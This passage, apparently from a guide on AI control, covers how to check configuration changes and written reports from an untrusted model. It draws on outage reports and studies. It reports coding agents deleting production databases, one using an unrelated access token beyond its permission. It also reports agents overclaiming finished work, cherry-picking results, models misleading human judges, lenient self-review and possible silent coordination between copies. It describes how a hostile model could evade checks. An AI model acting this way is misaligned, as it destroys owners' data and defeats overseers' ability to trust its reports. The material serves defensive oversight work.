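On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its Windows software a small file describing new attack techniques to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the resulting crashes to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition for this kind of file listed 21, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's validator checked the file against the definition and approved it. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of a list and crashed Windows. The update crashed more than 8.5 million machines, according to The Stack.

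Tests had missed the miscount because they used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to read that input. CrowdStrike says it released the July file partly because four earlier updates had worked. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing at startup before they could download a repair, and people had to fix them by hand. About 99% were back online ten days later.

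Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began with a policy that contained blank fields. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the company had released new quota-checking code two weeks earlier, one region at a time. The faulty part of that code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet, so it never ran during the staged release. The policy with blank fields then reached every region within seconds, and the service that authorises requests to Google Cloud crashed repeatedly around the world.

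Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The code had an off switch, which they finished applying within 40 minutes. In one large region, the restarting servers overloaded a database they all used, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began when staff changed database permissions to make users' access to some underlying tables explicit (Cloudflare, 2025). A query that listed the inputs for Cloudflare's bot detector did not specify a database, so after the change it returned duplicates. The detector normally used about 60 inputs, and its software had a limit of 200. The new list exceeded that limit, and the software that routes web traffic failed when it read the file containing the list. Cloudflare had not checked the file against the limit before sending it out.

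A job produced this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. The permissions change was reaching the database servers gradually, so some files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers first suspected an attack. Releasing the permissions change in stages did little to limit the damage, because each bad file went to the whole network at once. After about three hours, the engineers stopped the job, inserted an earlier file and restarted the traffic software. The remaining services took another two and a half hours to recover.

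Less than three weeks later, another Cloudflare outage affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers were gradually releasing a security measure when they found that an internal test tool didn't support it. The tool had no effect on customer traffic, according to Cloudflare, so the engineers switched it off through the system that updates every server within seconds. This exposed a bug in the traffic software.

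These were all accidents caused by trusted staff and systems. They show how large *H* can be for a single setting, but not how often an adversary would succeed. Companies write such reports only when something goes badly wrong, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The reports may also make the problem look easier than it is, because an outage is obvious within minutes, whereas an adversary could choose a change that breaks nothing, like the accountancy firm's new access.

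### AI agents in production

In early 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases to match a written description. Grigorev (alexeyondata) writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that a Terraform command run by the agent wiped the infrastructure behind a separate site, his course platform. Fortune (2026) traces the error to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which meant the automation could not distinguish real resources from duplicates it could delete.

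Tom's Hardware reports that the deletion also removed the recovery snapshots, and that Claude had advised against putting the two sites on shared infrastructure. Grigorev eventually got the database back with help from Amazon.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, says that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its volume backups in nine seconds with one request to the hosting company Railway. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. According to a bubbles.town summary of Crane's account, it then searched for another access token and found one in an unrelated file. That token was meant for managing web addresses, but it could also delete production data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue,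 deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

Other owners have been less lucky. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed its database, and that backups restored only part of the data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent that had access to a production server and erased months of work.

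Much of this evidence comes from the people who lost the data, and nobody knows how many agents do similar work without trouble. There is also no sign that any of the damage was deliberate. But the accounts these agents used already had permission to delete production data. An untrusted model with the same permissions could do the same damage on purpose, and nine seconds is too short for a person watching to stop it.

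### Checking the form and listing the effects

Schema validation is usually the quickest check. A schema lists the fields a setting must have and the values each may take, so a program can reject anything else. For example, it could require an approval limit to be a whole number from 0 to 10,000 and never blank. A rule against blank fields might have stopped Google's policy, and a maximum of 200 entries would have stopped Cloudflare's file. But a schema would accept a $5,000 limit whether it applied to every supplier or only to Acme.

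The schema can also fail to match the program, as CrowdStrike's did. An organisation can guard against this by loading the exact file into the exact version of the program that will use it, in a sandbox, and giving the program realistic work. CrowdStrike now tests every new update of this kind with real values instead of wildcards in each field.

A dry run calculates what a change would do without making it. Terraform's `plan` command lists every resource the change would create, alter or delete, and its `apply` command makes the change. Grigorev let the agent run both without reading the plan himself, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026). Reading the plan first would have given him a chance to see a production database among the deletions.

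The organisation should generate the list of changes itself, save it, and apply exactly the saved version. Otherwise the model could show a reviewer one plan and run another. A program can also read the list and stop the update if it includes a database or an unexpectedly large number of deletions.

A limit on deletions might have prevented much of another Cloudflare failure. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new clean-up task that was supposed to find blocks of customers' internet addresses awaiting removal. The task sent its request with a blank value, which the server treated as a request for every block, and then started deleting all of them. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, by which time about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had gone offline. Cloudflare had been automating this work to make its configuration changes safer. It now plans to stop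 changes automatically when they happen too fast or too broadly.

A dry run is only as accurate as its information about the live system. If the system changes between the dry run and the real run, its list of expected changes may be out of date. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if its own record of the system has changed since the plan was saved, but it may not detect changes that people made outside Terraform.

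### Proving what a setting allows

Access rules are simple enough for a solver to check every possible request, much as translation validation compares two versions of a short function. Amazon's Zelkova translates access policies into logical formulas. A reviewer can then ask whether there is any request *x* for which

new(*x*) and not old(*x*)

is true, meaning that the new policy allows something the old one refused. In the accountancy example, the old rule requires "invoice and on the list" and the new one only "invoice". The solver would find an invoice from a supplier who isn't on the list. If no such request exists, the new policy grants nothing extra to anyone.

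If an automatic check, which usually takes seconds, shows that a change only removes access, the company could therefore accept it without worrying about leaks. Removing access can still cause an outage, for example if the payment program can no longer read the ledger. When a change is supposed to grant access, the solver can describe the new access, but a person has to decide whether the company wants it.

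Some rules should hold whatever else changes, such as "nobody outside the company can read payroll files". The company can write these rules once, freeze them, and have the solver check each new policy against them. The proof covers only the policies the solver receives. If a separate system decides who belongs to the finance group, the analysis has to include that system or make an assumption about it.

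Batfish, an open-source tool, does something similar for networks. It reads the configuration files of routers and firewalls and models how they would forward traffic. Before installing new settings, the company can use it to check, for example, whether any machine on the public internet could reach the ledger database.

Such a tool has to interpret each setting exactly as the equipment does. In the Miami incident, the condition named "internal" matched more routes than its name suggests, because the router's software applies it to every route that isn't external. If an analyser had misread the condition as the engineers did, it would have approved the change. Cloudflare plans to add its own automatic check for rules with empty or faulty conditions.

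### Releasing a change in stages

A staged release applies a change to a small part of the system first. Software monitors measures such as error rates, then either extends the change to the next part or restores the old setting. This is one way to lower the share of harm left after containment (*r* in the earlier formula).

How much a staged release helps depends on whether monitoring detects the problem. Suppose each change first affects 1% of payments, and monitoring catches nine in ten bad changes at that stage while the rest go on to affect all payments. On average, about 11% of the harm remains. The running example with the 10% check then yields +$336 per artifact, compared with +$435 if monitoring caught every bad change at the first stage. An adversary would prefer changes that monitoring doesn't detect. For example, giving the accountancy firm access to every invoice doesn't raise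 any error rate, so a staged release would only expose the invoices more slowly.

The first stage also has to last long enough for the program to use the new setting. If the company pays its suppliers monthly, a one-day trial may never run the code that reads the new limit. Google's staged release in May 2025 failed for much the same reason.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a system that releases configuration changes gradually and restores the old settings automatically. If a program can't read a new file, it continues with the last one that worked. Cloudflare estimates that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible because that failure was obvious and immediate. One part of its network had more than 50 releases in a week under this method, so releasing changes gradually doesn't have to make them rare.

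The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that staged configuration isn't worthwhile for smaller companies, because building the system takes a lot of work and slows down their products. That may often be right for an organisation the size of Cloudflare's customers. But a small company can get some of the benefit with little effort and no special software. For example, it could apply a new approval limit to one supplier for a month and compare the payments with what it expected.

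Rollback has to keep working during the failure. In November, Cloudflare's security systems prevented staff from reaching some of the tools they needed, and Google's outage took down its own status page and some customers' monitoring. The company should keep the old settings and the means of restoring them somewhere that doesn't depend on the system being changed. It should also practise using them, as more than 200 Cloudflare staff did in a drill in April 2026.

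Two-person approval adds human judgement before the first stage. It works best if both people see the dry run's list of effects and any new access the solver found, since a harmful change can look harmless in the diff alone. If each spends ten minutes, the review costs about $16 at $47 an hour. The system also has to block the change until both approve. PocketOS's agent could delete the database without anyone's approval.

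### Changes that rollback can't undo

Rollback works well when restoring the old setting stops the harm. On 27 February 2026, a faulty setting in a safety filter caused errors for customers of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that automatic monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and that they ended the outage in just under two hours by restoring the old configuration and adding some capacity. Customers could then resend their failed requests.

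Deletions can be harder to undo than other configuration changes. When Cloudflare's engineers stopped the clean-up task in February, they could restore about 800 of the 1,100 address blocks fairly easily. For the other 300 or so, the task had also removed the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to rebuild those settings across the network and finished more than four hours after stopping the task.

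| Change | What remains after rollback | What can limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a database | The loss of every record without a usable backup | Delayed deletion and backups under a separate account |
| Publishes a password or secret key | Any copies that people have made | Replacing the password or key at once |
| Lets an outsider read the invoices | Whatever the outsider has already read or copied | Checking the new access before granting it |
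| Makes the model's account an administrator | Any accounts, keys or rules it created in the meantime | Refusing the change, or granting a narrower permission that expires |

The organisation can use the dry run to sort changes into these groups automatically, without relying on the model's description. A change that might delete data, expose a secret or widen access goes to people for approval, even if it is one line long.

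Operators can make some deletions reversible. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended a policy of keeping deleted data recoverable for 48 hours. An owner who notices the deletion within that time can easily recover the data. The model's account must not be able to shorten that period or permanently delete the held data.

A delay doesn't help if the data becomes wrong and nobody notices for a month, so the company also needs older backups. PocketOS kept backups, but Railway stored them in the same volume as the database, and one request deleted both. A backup under an account the model couldn't use would have survived. The company should regularly restore a backup to an empty machine and compare the result with the original, because a backup that looks complete may restore only half the ledger.

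## Checking natural-language reports

A written report can do harm only through the decisions it influences. If *p* is the chance that a misleading report changes a decision, and *L* is the loss from deciding wrongly, then the expected harm is *H* = *p* × *L*. For example, the untrusted model might report that the invoice program no longer pays anyone twice. In a staff newsletter, that claim could do almost no harm. But if it has a 50% chance of persuading the company to stop its manual checks, and stopping them too early would cost $1 million, *H* is $500,000.

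| Report | What a reader might do because of it | A quick check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | Give a task to the wrong person | Ask someone who was there | Points that nobody remembers |
| Bug report with a triggering input | Spend a day on a fix | Run the program on that input | Whether the suggested cause is right |
| Literature review | Adopt a method | Open the cited sources | Studies that the author didn't cite |
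| Experiment write-up | Release a new version | Rerun the script | Runs that the author didn't mention |
| Statement that a system is safe | Remove a safeguard | None | Every danger that nobody looked for |

A safety statement is the hardest kind of report to check because it is a claim about all cases, and people tend to want one just when they are about to rely on it. The reader can check it only by asking for the proofs, tests and settings behind it and checking those.

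### Sorting the claims in one report

Here is an invented report on a new duplicate check for the invoice program:

> We ran the old and new checks on 10,000 past invoices, which included 60 known duplicates. The old check caught 41 and the new one caught 57. The new check also blocked three valid invoices, which is an acceptable trade-off. It compares the supplier and the amount as well as the invoice number, as the bank's guidelines recommend. We found no other problems.

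| Claim | What the reader does | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| The checks caught 41 and 57 duplicates, and the new one blocked three valid invoices | Reruns the script | 5 minutes |
| The bank's guidelines recommend comparing supplier and amount | Opens the guidelines and reads the passage | 5 minutes |
| Three blocked invoices are an acceptable price | Finds out which three, then makes a judgement | 15 minutes |
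| There were no other problems, and nothing important is missing | Goes through everything the model tried and saw | 4 hours |

At $47 an hour, the first three rows cost about $20 and the last costs $188.

A rerun confirms only that the script produces those numbers. If the model also chose the invoices or decided which ones count as duplicates, the reader should check how it did so. Whoever is responsible for payments needs to know which invoices were blocked before deciding whether the result is acceptable, because three blocked invoices may be a minor problem unless they include an essential bill such as electricity.

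### What a report leaves out

Suppose the improvement had been much smaller, and the model had tried 20 versions of the new check. If none was really better than the old one, but each had a 5% chance of looking better by luck, the chance that at least one would look better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The model could then report only a version that looked better, without writing a false sentence. Rerunning its script on the same invoices would give the same good result.

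Running the script on invoices that the model has never seen takes little extra work and would probably expose the luck, but it won't expose every problem. For example, if the script skips foreign-currency invoices because the new check crashes on them, it will also skip those in the new batch.

Selective framing is harder to notice, because the data may be complete. "Caught 57 of 60 duplicates" and "missed three duplicates worth $400,000" can describe the same result. A reader can check a stated claim against the records, but to find an omission they have to read through the records and know enough about payments to recognise what matters.

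In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Both systems favoured experiments that did well on the test data, even when their training or validation results were weak. Both also sometimes generated their own data or used only part of the supplied data, without mentioning it in the paper. An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers detected flaws with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%.

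Newer agents do this too. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained once the researchers corrected for it.

AI agents don't always report their results selectively. In two case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents started with marketable claims but gave them up in favour of negative results. Seven of eleven people had expected the agent to cherry-pick or otherwise massage its results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents report selectively.

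Access to the records helps only if a checker can navigate them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) calls a research agent auditable if checking its claims takes far less effort than producing them. An earlier system called the AI Scientist did not meet that standard, because independent evaluators spent hours tracing one contradictory result through its code and logs, nearly as much work as doing the research. In a test described in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors looked for claims that the researchers had deliberately inflated. The auditors did better with DiscoveryAgent's structured records than with those of two other agents, although DiscoveryAgent's developers ran the comparison.

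### False citations and misplaced numbers

Looking up a reference takes a minute, yet expert reviewers often don't do it. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports references to nonexistent works in nearly 300 papers, mostly from 2025, from three series of language-technology conferences.

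These citations are still rare in the published literature as a whole. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study that found 4,046 of them among about 97 million biomedical references, or one in 24,000. Language models on their own produce them much more often. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites tests of 13 models in which the rate of false citations ranged from 14% to 95%.

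A program can look up every reference in a report, but it can wrongly flag more real references than it catches false ones. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in AI survey papers were fabricated. Most of those were errors in how the software extracted the citations, and the corrected figure is about 0.14%. A person should therefore check each flagged reference before anyone accuses the author.

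A real source may also fail to support the sentence that cites it, so the reader has to open it. Similarly, a real number may not support the claim it appears in. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a benchmark in which nine AI agents wrote 135 papers on open research problems, and an AI judge passed only 21 for integrity. In a sample of 256 numerical claims, about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. In the invoice report, for example, 57 might be the number of duplicates an earlier version of the check caught on an easier set of invoices.

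Searching the files for each number is therefore a poor check, and it accepted 87% to 95% of the misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also tests whether the words around a number identify the right result. It certified 85 claims, about a quarter of the total, and human annotators could trace 78 of those to the right source. The annotators could also trace most of the claims it didn't certify. An organisation can use such a program to reduce the number of claims a person has to check, but shouldn't reject a claim just because the program couldn't certify it.

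### Reports of finished work

When an agent finishes a task, it usually reports what it did, and that report may be all anyone reads. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. The sessions came from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, so the rate inside companies could differ.

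Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy in production, but the health check had examined the previous version. The tests and the health check really had passed, so a reader who confirmed only that would have accepted both reports.

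Claims of a complete review are also unreliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files with planted defects. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it, yet agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs.

| What the agent reported | Share of the incomplete runs |
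|---|---|
| Explicitly claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues built the five tasks to require thorough reading, so agents may do better on ordinary tasks. The results don't show that any agent meant to deceive.

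This kind of omission is easy to catch because the set of files is finite. A program can check whether the agent opened every file it had to review, using a log the agent can't edit. But the agent may open a file without reading all of it. In 18% of the runs where it opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

Admissions of failure have been more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the claims of success. But a hostile model could admit a small failure to make the rest of its report more believable.

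### Clear explanations and persuasive ones

A good explanation can make a model's answer easier to check, but a model can also explain a wrong answer well. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model to do both. They gave a large model, the prover, school maths problems with known answers. They rewarded it in its helpful role for correct solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, rated as correct, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated as correct. Each round, they retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds.

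The verifier became harder to fool, and people who had 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. When Kirchner and colleagues instead rewarded only correct answers, the prover solved more problems, but people found its solutions much harder to judge. The accuracy lost by training for clarity is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check, though nobody has yet measured how much this helps human readers.

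The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the same training, and people caught fewer of them. Kirchner and colleagues caution that this part of the study was a pilot with possible design flaws. The method also requires right answers during training, which are rarely available for the questions people commission reports about. A clear explanation from an untrusted author makes checking quicker but isn't evidence that the conclusion is true.

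*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect without giving the model a sneaky role. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. After this training, models answered questions about long stories no more accurately, but people with three minutes per question accepted 65% of the wrong answers in one setup, up from 41%. People with ten minutes per program accepted 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected quotations and more convincing invented evidence.

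Part of this result probably comes from mistakes in the setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had a determinable answer. The model that assigned the rewards never saw the stories. As a result, being persuasive was almost the only way to earn a reward. Chandna and colleagues reran one setup with the full stories, a newer model and other fixes, and accuracy rose to 72% with no sign of the misleading behaviour. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other setups.

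Their criticism makes the 2024 figures a poor guide to how often ordinary training produces misleading models. But when people had only three minutes and a model argued persuasively, they did accept most of the wrong answers. An untrusted model could write such arguments on purpose, so a reader who has three minutes for an important report should check one decisive claim instead of skimming the whole text.

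### Help from a critic or a debate

A second model can list a report's faults, which saves time if the list is specific, as Christiano argued about security holes. Assuming each objection takes three minutes to confirm, five take 15 minutes and cost about $12, compared with $86 for a full expert review in GDPval.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming and logic problems. A stronger model proposed and defended a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Further rounds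 of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less computation. Five pairings are too few to settle when critics help, and reports often concern questions without such clear answers.

Debate has also helped people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a short debate between two AI models, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Reading one model's case for a single answer didn't help, which is a concern for reports because they usually present one author's case. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

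Even after a debate, people were wrong 42% of the time, so an organisation shouldn't base a million-dollar decision on one. The researchers also made sure that one side of each debate argued for the truth. A critic that is a copy of the untrusted model might not do that, just as an agent may approve its own bad patch.

AI judges have their own weaknesses. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that they treat an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it completed the task. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites audits in which automated reviewers overrated AI-written papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers with a different model and different software, twice as many passed.

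Giving the judge precise questions seems to help. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra work reports with the records behind them. When they asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. A version that checked for each kind of misreporting in their classification caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were right. It still missed 13%, slightly more than the 10% missed by the check that lost money in the running example. These were also ordinary misstatements that nobody had tried to hide from a detector.

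Cunningham (2025) predicts in *LLM verification* that documents will come with a checklist of properties, such as accurate facts, that several AI models have verified. The reader would have to run those models independently, because a checklist from an untrusted author would itself need checking.

### Before acting on a report

The company could handle the invoice report like this:

1. Before the work starts, it asks for the raw data, a script that produces every number, a list of every run including the failed ones, and the exact passage behind each citation.
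2. It reruns the script in a sandbox, first on the original invoices and then on invoices the model hasn't seen.
3. It marks every claim that would change the decision if it were false, and checks each of those in full.
4. It draws a random sample of the remaining claims after the report arrives, so that the model can't know which ones it will check.
5. It compares the task it set with the log of what the model did, and looks for missing files, dropped data and unreported runs.

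As with random audits of artifacts, sampling mainly catches faults that recur. In a longer report with 60 claims, three of them false, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of including at least one of the false ones. If only one claim is false, the chance falls to 17%. Checking the sample costs about $39 at five minutes per claim. Finding a false claim is a good reason to distrust the other 50, but finding none is only weak evidence that any single unchecked claim is true.

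Some claims that a decision depends on would take too much work to check. The company can then make a smaller decision, such as using the new duplicate check while keeping the manual one for another month. That way, staff can still catch duplicates that the new check misses and the report didn't mention.

However good the report is, the company still has to inspect the work it describes. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output in both development cases, but the model had never run the file it handed over.

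## Deciding what the model may write

Checking a proof with a proof checker can cost a few cents, while thoroughly checking one report can take hours. A single rule for everything an untrusted model writes would either waste reviewers' time or let dangerous work through, so an AI control protocol can set a default for each kind of artifact. Some kinds need only an automatic check, while others also need a person's review. Under a "draft only" rule, people can use the model's text as raw material, but a person decides on every line and answers for the final version. The strictest rule is to refuse the work and have someone else do it.

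The times in this table are assumptions for a company like the one with the invoice program.

| Artifact | Human checking cost | What the check leaves open | Harm if subtly bad | Containment available | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a frozen statement | None per proof | Bugs in the proof checkers | As high as the decision that relies on it | Rechecking after each checker fix, limits on what the program can do | Accept after an automatic check |
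| Specification | Hours, once | Requirements that nobody thought of | Very high, because everything built on it inherits the flaw | Limits outside the program, such as a spending cap | Draft only |
| New test | 2 minutes | Cases that the test skips | Moderate and delayed | Sandbox, with the old tests still in place | Accept after review |
| Patch | 45 minutes | Rare inputs and effects on other code | High if the code can move money or data | Staged release and rollback | Accept after review |
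| Configuration change | 30 minutes | Effects that the dry run doesn't model | High, often within seconds | Staged release and rollback, except for leaks and deletions | Accept after review |
| Report | 20 minutes if rerunnable, otherwise 60 | Omissions | As high as the cost of a wrong decision | A smaller or reversible decision | Accept after review |

### Why each default, and when to change it

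Proofs get the most lenient rule because a program checks every step. That rule no longer applies if two checkers disagree about the proof, or if the statement uses a definition supplied by the model, in which case a person has to read the definition first. A proof alone also shouldn't authorise anything that could ruin the company, since one unfixed bug in the checker might let a false proof through.

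The model should draft specifications but not finalize them, because no program can check whether they match what people want. If a specification is very small, such as a table with the right answer for each of eight settings, the model may write it subject to ordinary review. Objections to a specification need even less scrutiny. In the Vero benchmark, Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that a reference program was wrong. A checker can confirm such proofs, and they exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

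A new test needs a short review, in which someone compares its expected result with the specification. A program can make the comparison if the expected results come from a trusted source, such as the bank's own test system. An edit to an old test should be treated like a specification, because it changes what the organisation requires of its code.

Patches need review because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A refactoring can be accepted automatically if a solver certifies that it doesn't change the program's behaviour. A patch can also be accepted automatically if it comes with a proof that it meets a frozen specification, provided the specification covers every effect that could do serious harm. The organisation should refuse a patch that contains compiled code or that its reviewers can't understand.

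The company can accept a configuration change automatically if a solver confirms that the change only removes access and the company releases it in stages. The company should refuse any change that gives the model's own account more access, and a person should write any deletion that no backup could reverse.

Even a correct check can go out of date before the change it approved takes effect. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as changing the structure of a database. In some trials, another process altered the database between the last check and the agent's action, so checks made beforehand gave no protection. A guard that rechecked every condition as part of the change let nothing unsafe through in 216 trials. An approval should therefore list the conditions it depends on, so that the system can recheck them when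 it applies the change.

Reports need review mainly because they may leave things out. A bug report that includes a triggering input can be accepted automatically, since running the program on that input shows whether the bug is real. A summary that nobody will act on can go unchecked. But the company should not remove a safeguard based only on a report that the system is safe.

### Keeping the two sides of a check apart

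A check compares an artifact with a standard, such as a patch with a test or a proof with a statement. If one model wrote both, a match doesn't show that either is correct. Suppose the model treats "0042" and "42" as different invoices in its patch and makes the same mistake in its test. The test will pass, and the company will pay the same invoice twice. A hostile model could create such a match on purpose.

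Someone other than the untrusted model should therefore write whatever defines correctness. The model shouldn't write both a specification and the proof that relies on it, both a patch and the tests used to decide whether to accept it, or both a configuration change and the only report that justifies it. It may still send tests with its patch, as long as the organisation doesn't treat them as grounds for acceptance. It may also write a program together with a proof of its correctness, as agents do in Vero, because the checker compares both with a statement that someone else wrote.

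*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes dividing the work among three roles. A builder writes the program, a verifier gathers evidence about it, and a human approves in advance what the evidence must show and makes the final decision. The verifier writes its first tests from the specification, before it sees the code. The builder never sees these tests. When one fails, the builder learns only which input caused the failure, what the program did and which requirement it broke, so the builder has less opportunity to tailor its code to the tests.

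Sion and April tried the verifier on three small services with 46 planted faults. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. A separate copy of the same model, with no access to the builder's conversation, caught 95.4%. The faults that the builder's tests missed tended to be in details it had programmed correctly but never tested. For example, one service used a key to prevent duplicate payments, and the builder had correctly tied that key to the user instead of the login session. None of the builder's tests would have failed if a later patch had changed this.

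This is evidence that a fresh copy writes more complete tests. Every program the builder wrote was correct, so the result doesn't show whether those tests would catch deliberate flaws or misunderstandings that both copies share. The fresh copy's tests would also have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after Sion and April corrected a fault in their own test software.

Models can also be lenient towards their own code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) asked ten models to judge finished code, half of it wrong, without telling them who had written it. Three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, but only 37% to 52% of the wrong code from other models. The other seven accepted most wrong code regardless of who wrote it, which left less room for a difference between their own code and others'. Across all ten, 53% of the verdicts were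 right, barely better than guessing. Using a different reviewer avoids this leniency, but the new reviewer may still be too inaccurate to rely on.

### Copies that fail together or cooperate

One objection is that separate copies of one model have the same training and will make the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that, without an outside specification, an AI reviewer can only check code against the code itself. It adds that two reviewers whose mistakes are correlated will together miss nearly as many bugs as either one alone.

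Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of bad artifacts, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

| Correlation (ρ) | Share both miss if *m* = 10% | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | +$345 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | −$105 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10% | −$555 |

The last column assumes that $50 pays for both checks. Whether the second checker makes the work worth accepting depends on a correlation that few organisations have measured.

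Programs from different models fail together more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of human programmers. They ran 48 programs, all written from one specification, on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the programs, across different agents and programming languages, calculated the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

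Ron and colleagues still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 by taking a majority vote among three programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement expected from independent failures, but less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. Copies are therefore worth using against accidental errors, but multiplying their miss rates doesn't give a valid combined rate, because their failures aren't independent.

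Copies might also cooperate. A verifier that recognised a deliberate flaw as its own model's work could approve it without exchanging messages with the builder. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a much simpler kind of silent coordination. Thirteen models played one-round games in which each player knew the payoffs and that the other player was the same model. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the standard game-theoretic benchmark for uncoordinated play in nearly all the two-player games. Gemini reached the best possible joint result in five of the seven types of game. Smaller models did less well, and worse still in team games, which the two commercial models didn't play.

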